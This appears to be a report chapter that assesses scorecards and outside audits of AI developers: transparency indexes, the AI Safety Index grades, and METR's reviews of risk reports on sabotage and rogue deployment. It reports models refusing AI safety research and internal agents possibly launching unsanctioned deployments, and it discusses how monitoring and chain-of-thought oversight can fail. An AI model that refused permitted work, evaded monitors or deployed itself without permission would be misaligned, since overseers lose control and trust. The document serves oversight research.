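A high score does not mean that a developer works carefully. One question covers the pay, location and protections of the people who write or label training data. Google described guidelines for selecting suitable workers, paying them above the local living wage and piloting each project first, but it scored zero because it gave no details about the people who had worked on its flagship model. Another developer, Writer, earned the point after answering that where it had used data produced by other companies' employees, it was "not aware of their data labor practices".

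The markers followed the rules, which give a developer this point if it discloses that it does not know how the workers are treated. Wan and colleagues introduced several allowances of this kind after discussions with companies, because developers often depend on suppliers for the information. The public can learn from Writer's answer that the company may have bought people's work without finding out what they were paid. But a developer that had asked its suppliers, disliked the answer and kept quiet would have scored lower than one that never asked and said so.

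The 2024 edition had a similar rule for cleaning training data. A developer could earn the point by stating that it did no further filtering after choosing its sources. If a future edition included a question on whether graders can see a model's chain of thought, a developer could presumably earn the point by disclosing that it had never checked.

The index is meant to measure transparency, so it doesn't take points away for embarrassing answers. Doing so would give developers another reason to stay silent. Once a developer admits to a careless practice, customers can complain about it and regulators can ask questions, while a hidden practice may continue for years. But the total score is not a grade for the company's conduct. Grading conduct would require standards for good practice, like those in the AI Safety Index, a separate scorecard.

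A certificate can set such a standard for a single property. The composer Ed Newton-Rex founded the non-profit Fairly Trained in 2024 after resigning from the AI company Stability AI. It certifies generative models whose developers had permission to use their training data. All the data must be licensed for training, in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, or owned by the developer. Applicants describe their sources in writing and must keep records of the data they used. A developer that relies on fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, does not qualify, even if it says so openly.

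IBM earned every point for training data in 2025 but would probably fail this test, because it trains on large collections of web pages, most of whose owners never granted a licence. A certified developer could keep its list of sources secret and score badly on the index. The certificate is more useful to a musician who wants to know whether a company took songs without permission, but it doesn't show how the company tested its model or what its graders rewarded.

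Certification is also voluntary, and companies that expect to fail have no reason to apply. A company without a certificate may therefore have failed or never applied. The first companies to be certified were mostly small makers of music generators. Even for certified models, Fairly Trained depends heavily on the developer's account of its data. A single undeclared batch of copyrighted work would make the certificate false, and Choi and colleagues' tests of training data were least able to detect undeclared additions.

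## Grading developers' safety practices

Some scorecards rely on experts to judge developers' practices, rather than counting disclosures as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it hopes the grades will put reputational pressure on companies.

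### What the reviewers saw

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, company policies, test scores and news reports. The staff also sent each company 35 questions on matters that rarely become public, such as how it treats whistleblowers and whether it pays its outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

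Reviewers received grading sheets that set out the evidence on each company for each indicator. Some entries are detailed. On outside testing before release, OpenAI said that it gave testers access to GPT-5.5 for two to three weeks, that it offers to pay them, and that it has the final say over what its system card reports about their findings. It also said that the testers finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. For the indicator on independent review of a company's own safety tests, the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

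At least one figure in the sheets is questionable. Google's model has a listed average of 0.87 on five safety tests, but its five scores average 0.70. The higher figure is the average of only four scores and omits a zero for social bias. The zero may well be a technical failure, but the sheet includes no explanation for leaving it out.

Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The grading sheets described what each letter meant, but reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. In the Risk Assessment domain, an A requires comprehensive tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled harm. This scale combines the quality of a company's tests with the danger of its product, so a reviewer would have no obvious grade for a company whose excellent tests showed that its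 model was dangerous.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US GPA scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
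|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
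| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored worst on Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Six companies failed, and the reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three that passed. Those three did better mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

Current Harms is the only domain based mostly on results instead of policies and procedures. It combines scores on safety tests with a record of incidents, privacy practices and military work. Alibaba's model did very well on some of the tests. Meta's new model had no test scores, so Meta's D- must rest on other evidence, including a $375 million penalty in New Mexico for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

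The most widely reported finding was that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model came too close to a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made such a promise in some form. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

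Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B- in the next edition. The reviewers considered Anthropic's new framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited it with outside reviews and a named officer in charge. Those are real improvements, but a reader who saw only the grade would not know that the company had withdrawn what many people regarded as its most important promise.

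### How six grades become one

Anthropic's domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

but its published overall score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. The overall score is an average of exact domain scores, whereas the table prints each domain score as a letter. If three reviewers gave a company B, B and B-, its exact score would be 2.9. The printed grade would be a B-, which converts back to only 2.7.

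The institute evidently rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its overall grade is a C+. For all nine companies, the average of the printed letter grades is lower than the published score, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai). Rounding down also makes small changes look bigger. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from a C+ in December to a C in July, though its score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

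Readers may reasonably disagree with giving every domain the same weight. Someone worried about harm that is already happening might give half the weight to Current Harms and divide the rest equally among the other five domains. Someone interested only in how companies manage risk might leave out Current Harms and Information Sharing. The next table shows the results of both weightings, calculated from the letter grades because the institute does not publish exact domain scores.

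| Company | Published score | Letters, equal weights | Half the weight on Current Harms | Without Current Harms and Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.33 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.35 |
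| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With half the weight on Current Harms, Meta drops from fourth to sixth, behind Alibaba and Z.ai. The rounding is too small to explain this drop. In the last column, xAI rises from seventh to fifth, but a printed F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so the exact scores might put xAI behind the two Chinese companies again.

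No weighting of the letter grades can change the order of the top three companies, because in every domain Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. (The reviewers thought OpenAI slightly better than Anthropic at Risk Assessment, but both have a C+.) A customer choosing between Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take the ranking as the panel's settled opinion. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful, since they are only 0.01 apart.

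### How little of the grade concerns training

None of the 37 indicators covers what a developer's graders rewarded, where its pretraining data came from, or how it checks its training software for faults. The closest is User Privacy, which measures whether a company trains on its customers' conversations by default. All nine companies do, though several make exceptions for business customers. Another indicator gives credit for publishing a description of how a model should behave. Such a document states the developer's aims for training, but not how it trained the model or whether it achieved those aims.

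The index covers testing and approval much better. Five of the six indicators in Risk Assessment concern tests of the model or outside checks of those tests. The four in Safety Frameworks concern how a company identifies dangers, sets limits and decides what to do when a model reaches those limits. One in Existential Safety covers how a company monitors the models its own staff use.

If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, these ten would carry

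1/6 × (5/6 + 4/4 + 1/4) ≈ 35 per cent

of the overall grade. User Privacy, one of nine indicators in its domain, would carry 1/6 × 1/9, or about 2 per cent. Reviewers chose their own weights, so the true shares are unknown, but it would take very lopsided weights to make training a large part of the grade.

The reviewers had evidence of one of the training faults of 2026. In the Risk Assessment sheet, the entry for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions a "CoT-supervision bug, 7.8%", the error that had exposed the model's chain of thought to graders. It takes up a few words in a long list of things Anthropic had examined, with no explanation of why it might matter. The institute's summary of the reviewers' comments on that domain does not mention the bug, but it does report that one reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment, which rely partly on reading the model's reasoning. A specialist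 would have recognised the problem, but someone grading nine companies from dozens of pages of dense tables could easily have missed it.

### Rubrics for frameworks and promises

Other scorecards cover a narrower range of practices in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The researchers all work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion has a set weight, whereas the institute's reviewers each apply their own weights.

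Scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural for a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments in the frameworks are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept them. This is a problem for auditors, who would have to use the same documents as their criteria.

The institute's reviewers reached a similar conclusion, that companies rarely put a number on the level of risk that would trigger stronger safeguards. This is weaker confirmation than a fully independent review would provide, because the index takes its four indicators for Safety Frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence but had no part in the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, both scorecards could contain the same mistake.

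Stelling and colleagues assessed only published frameworks, while the index also grades companies that have not published one. It gives Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which has published a framework, a D- for Safety Frameworks, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D. The small difference is defensible because xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act on its limits, but it does little to encourage companies to write a framework.

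An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and would give each criterion a separate letter grade. It was meant for governments, academics and campaigners judging the frameworks that companies had begun to publish. Separate grades would have suited Anthropic's new framework, which was more detailed than the previous one but dropped a commitment.

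Developers can also be graded on whether they keep their promises to governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the AI Safety Index ranks it second, with a C. These results are compatible, because a company can do most of what it promised and still fall far short of what a panel of experts thinks necessary.

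The two scorecards treat missing disclosures differently. Wang and colleagues gave zero to the many companies that had disclosed nothing about their commitment to protect model weights from theft, so the average score on that commitment was only 17 per cent. The Future of Life Institute left this kind of security out of its AI Safety Index because companies rarely disclose anything about it. A company that keeps quiet about its security therefore gets zero from Wang and colleagues and loses nothing on the index, whether its security is excellent or poor.

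### Objections to the grades

A grade based mostly on public documents may reward good writing. The institute largely concedes this. It cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true, and it finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Its survey is meant to fill some of the gaps, but the companies supply those answers too.

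Answering the survey may raise a company's grade. xAI answered for the December edition but not for July, and its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta answered only for July, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI got an F for Current Harms both times, so its fall came entirely from the other domains, where a company's own account counts for more. Meta also published a fuller framework and a long safety report between the two editions, so its rise can't be attributed to the survey alone, and nobody outside the panel can separate these effects.

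Reviewers sometimes grade a company's conduct as well as its written policies. They thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They knew about the dispute because it had become public. Lawsuits and leaks often reveal how a company treats its staff or customers, but rarely what happened in a training run.

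Another objection is that the reviewers think alike. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a reviewer who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has called for proof that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. Another reviewer, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements.

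A uniformly strict panel lowers everyone's grades without changing their order, so this objection affects the letter grades more than the ranking. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B instead of a C+, but Anthropic would probably still have come first. Opinions about methods that the reviewers share are a bigger problem. One reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". Many researchers would disagree, and a company that had invested heavily in interpretability could lose marks because the panel disagreed with its approach.

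Mistral raised a similar complaint with Axios, saying that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though this lets customers add the safety controls they need and outsiders examine the models. One indicator does count against releasing weights, since anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, but another takes account of whether customers can run a model privately, which published weights make possible. Z.ai also releases its best model's weights, and it received a C- for Current Harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral's model did much worse on several of the safety tests, and the company has no safety framework and did not answer the survey. Releasing weights may have lowered Mistral's grades, but it doesn't explain an F in five domains.

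The institute that publishes the grades is not neutral either. Its president, Max Tegmark, wants "an FDA for AI" that would make companies convince experts a model is safe before selling it (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). The institute also recruited public figures to sign a statement opposing work towards superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. With equal weights, the two would make up about 3 per cent of the overall grade, too little to change it much, but companies that dislike the institute's politics can fairly object to them.

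Volunteer reviewers do the grading, and the institute publishes the sheets they used, so anyone can check them for slanted evidence. But the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. An advocate can still produce an honest scorecard, and few neutral organisations have offered to do this work. The institute would lose very little by dropping the two indicators, which critics can easily attack.

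The overall grade also leaves out a lot. Anthropic's overall score barely changed between December and July, going from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed. Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+ and Information Sharing from an A- to a B+, while the other four rose. The institute publishes the domain grades and a summary of the reviewers' comments alongside the overall grade, which solves the problem for readers who look at them.

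Tegmark told Kulp that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and gave Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. In July he told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions. The Google example is a change in disclosure, and outsiders cannot check the internal discussions.

### Whether the reviewers agree with one another

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and doesn't report how closely the reviewers agree, which is a significant gap in a scorecard built on expert judgement. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the two markers of each answer initially agreed 89 per cent of the time. That index uses yes-or-no questions, which make agreement easier, so the Safety Index's reviewers would almost certainly agree less, but the size of the difference matters.

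An average grade doesn't show how much reviewers disagree. A company scores 2.0 if all six reviewers give it a C, but also if three give it an A and three give it an F.

The grades of the weaker companies seem unstable. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July, while Anthropic's three overall scores were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. Nothing DeepSeek did obviously explains the swing, though it may have improved and then slipped back. The panel and the indicators changed between editions, and reviewers had very little evidence about DeepSeek. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at companies like it, while others thought the absence of reported scandals worth noting, so the grade depends on how each reviewer treats missing evidence.

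Small disagreements between reviewers can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points in July 2026. If one of six reviewers in a domain had given it a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 1/36, or about 0.03, enough to keep its C+.

The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. It could also have two panels grade the same sheets separately, ideally with one made up of people less worried about AI. If both ranked the companies in roughly the same order, the complaint about like-minded reviewers would be much weaker.

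## Outside reviews based on a developer's internal evidence

Scorecard makers mostly see what companies publish or choose to tell them. Developers have shown internal evidence to a few outside reviewers, and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wrote nearly all of the resulting published reviews. METR takes no compensation for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access to models and free tokens. It relies on donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

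### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic decided which dangers the report would cover, and METR assessed whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The work took ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report, a critique by a separate team inside Anthropic, and sample data from earlier safety tests.

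METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for revealing misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

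This is the clearest case of an outside reviewer exposing a training fault at a frontier developer. METR asked a good question, and Anthropic's own staff provided the evidence. The question would have achieved nothing if the staff had investigated carelessly or withheld what they found.

METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR approach other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is weak reassurance about a company of Anthropic's size. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had increased for the newer model. It said at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

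METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the company had overstated some of its evidence. For example, Anthropic cited its success in finding objectives that researchers had planted in models, as in the auditing game. METR replied that those objectives produced broad, surprising behaviour that was easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic could find subtler faults. The final version of the review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

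METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested future steps to do so, but they were not enough. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 during training. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on that model without mentioning the main error, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, a month after the review. If Anthropic had not yet noticed the error when METR did its review, METR could have found it only by reading what the graders received.

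METR did get closer to the training process in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which a model trains, for incentives to seek power. METR objected that the report gave too little information about this scan. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of environments, which staff had checked briefly by hand. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor, but still wanted Anthropic to ask the scanning model more explicitly what the scoring rewarded.

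The review took three weeks. METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and asked more than two dozen questions. In one reply, Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the test than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

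METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before a model's release will not have that evidence.

Anthropic revised its report within a week of seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Readers can see what changed because METR published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends the first review, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Companies can tidy up their work before the public sees an auditor's opinion, and publishing both reviews is a good solution to that problem.

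### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR's most critical finding, in May 2026, concerned the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D), including AI research. Anthropic argued that it could not, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

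The lowest estimate an employee could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 would have chosen it even if each had put the chance at 40 per cent. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warns that this wording may have nudged them towards lower estimates.

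Three employees had first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers, relying on the company's summary of the survey. It corrected the mistake only after asking more questions about the survey.

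METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

This engagement began on 6 March and METR published its findings on 8 May. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and removed that objection from an updated version of its review. The other problems with the survey remained. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

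### Four companies at once

METR next assessed companies' internal use of AI, rather than a report that one of them had written. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside frontier developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure.

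Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests, combined the results with this information, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. In it, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

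No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only small changes in response. But until a company had approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without any announcement. METR offered this option to maintain good relations with the companies. As a result of the option, readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

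METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A customer can learn from the report that the industry has a problem, but not which company handles it worst.

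The evidence about training was limited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the sources behind the assessment, including the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic and OpenAI could truthfully say this even though some of their graders had seen the reasoning by accident. An auditor would have to ask whether such training had happened at all, even by accident, and verify the answer.

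METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A second round would be more useful than the first if METR reported which of its recommendations each company had followed.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The longest engagement addressed the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's account of the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times.

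Anthropic shared data with METR on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, and the test scores of unreleased models, as METR explains in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR had never seen so much of a developer's training process. In October Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands.

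METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The main evidence METR could publish is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who relied on the index alone could therefore believe that progress had barely accelerated. METR had other reasons for its estimate, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing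 confidential information that could help other developers progress faster.

METR published a list of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what might slow its research. The list shows readers where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR on much of the conclusion. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the report to be released. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

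Halfway through the review, Anthropic also removed from its scope a planned check of how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders have no indication of what it would have found. METR disclosed the decision and left readers to judge it.

The close contact also led to a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. AI companies want to hire people with the skills to do these reviews, so the problem will probably recur.

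The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

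The public statement was technically consistent with 1.97, but it left out how close the company was to the line and how unsure it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A scorecard based on public documents could not have found the discrepancy, because finding it required reading both versions.

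### Who controls what readers see

METR's agreements gave companies different powers over what METR published. A company could have a veto without using it, or have only the right to redact but redact heavily.

| Review | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Check the review before publication, mainly for confidential information | Made no changes |
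| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact or veto | Had METR reword one minor issue |
| February risk report, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | The companies removed some supporting details |
| August risk report, section on misalignment, October 2026 | Redact or veto | Made no redactions |
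| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted by far the most from the assessment for which it had shared the most information. This is to be expected, because reviewers who read only a company's prepared report learn few secrets that need protecting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, and nothing in it needed redacting. A lack of redactions may therefore indicate that the reviewers had less access than those whose reviews were redacted.

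A veto is more dangerous than a redaction because it can suppress the conclusion as well as the evidence. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the two reviews of early 2026 were under way, so people would probably have noticed if either had not been published. METR wants to limit companies' rights to redact. The terms of the November assessment allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

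Reviewers can also judge redactions on the public's behalf. Anthropic said that four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. It thought the remaining redactions were reasonable. OpenAI's agreement with METR over GPT-5 also led to redactions, which covered material including details of the assurance checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

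These judgements depend on METR's willingness to criticise companies whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it objects to redactions, and that it was less likely to contest them in the Frontier Risk Report because it wanted to preserve good relationships.

### Tests by governments and competitors

Government institutes have tested more models before release than METR has reviewed companies, but these tests differ from METR's reviews. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measuring how well they performed tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development. Governments can bring expertise to such tests that private evaluators lack, particularly on weapons.

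Such a test usually doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. The British institute found, for instance, that some of Anthropic's earlier models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. When METR reviewed that claim, it asked what had caused the change, because the improvement meant little without an explanation. Anthropic gave one privately, and METR withdrew its objection. More testing could have confirmed the drop in refusals, but the explanation had to come from the people who trained the model.

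METR also runs tests of this kind. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through Anthropic's API and received little other information. The tasks were too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities. METR did not try to determine whether Anthropic had followed its own rules during training, and could not have done so from these tasks.

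In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, using safety tests that each had developed for its own models. Competitors have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, and each company learned where its own models did worse. But a competitor has a stake in the result, so it is not a third party, and no company would willingly show its training methods to its closest rival. The exercise covered the behaviour of finished models, not the records of how either company had trained and approved them.

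Neither kind of test is a process audit, because the testers do not systematically examine how a company made its model. Testers could have run both perfectly on Opus 4.6 without discovering that graders had seen its reasoning. METR's reviews come closer to a process audit because they use internal evidence about training, monitoring and decisions. But most of them examined a company's arguments about risk rather than the training records behind those arguments, and none covered the whole process from data to release.

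### Which developers have had a review

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each had a published review in which outsiders used internal evidence about the company's practices. No such review appears to be public for the other five companies graded in the AI Safety Index, which are xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral.

Anthropic has had the most reviews of this kind. Apart from the Frontier Risk Report, METR has published seven reviews or exercises at the company, including a three-week attack on its monitoring system and two reviews of sections of the August risk report.

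OpenAI comes second, with Redwood's review of the grading accident and the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October 2026 METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

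Google and Meta have taken part only in the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR discouraged comparisons and let companies keep their information anonymous. The public therefore has an outside reviewer's verdict on specific practices at just two frontier developers.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have not had a review, though METR tested models from both after release, without either company's involvement. xAI has given METR access and tokens, but METR lists no review of it. Outside the nine, METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but it has published no review of Amazon. Microsoft does not appear to have had a review either.

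The number of reviewers may grow sooner than the number of companies reviewed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. More reviewers would help, because METR's methods and mistakes currently affect almost the entire record. An error in METR's account of the employee survey went uncorrected for two months, and nobody else had the evidence to correct it.

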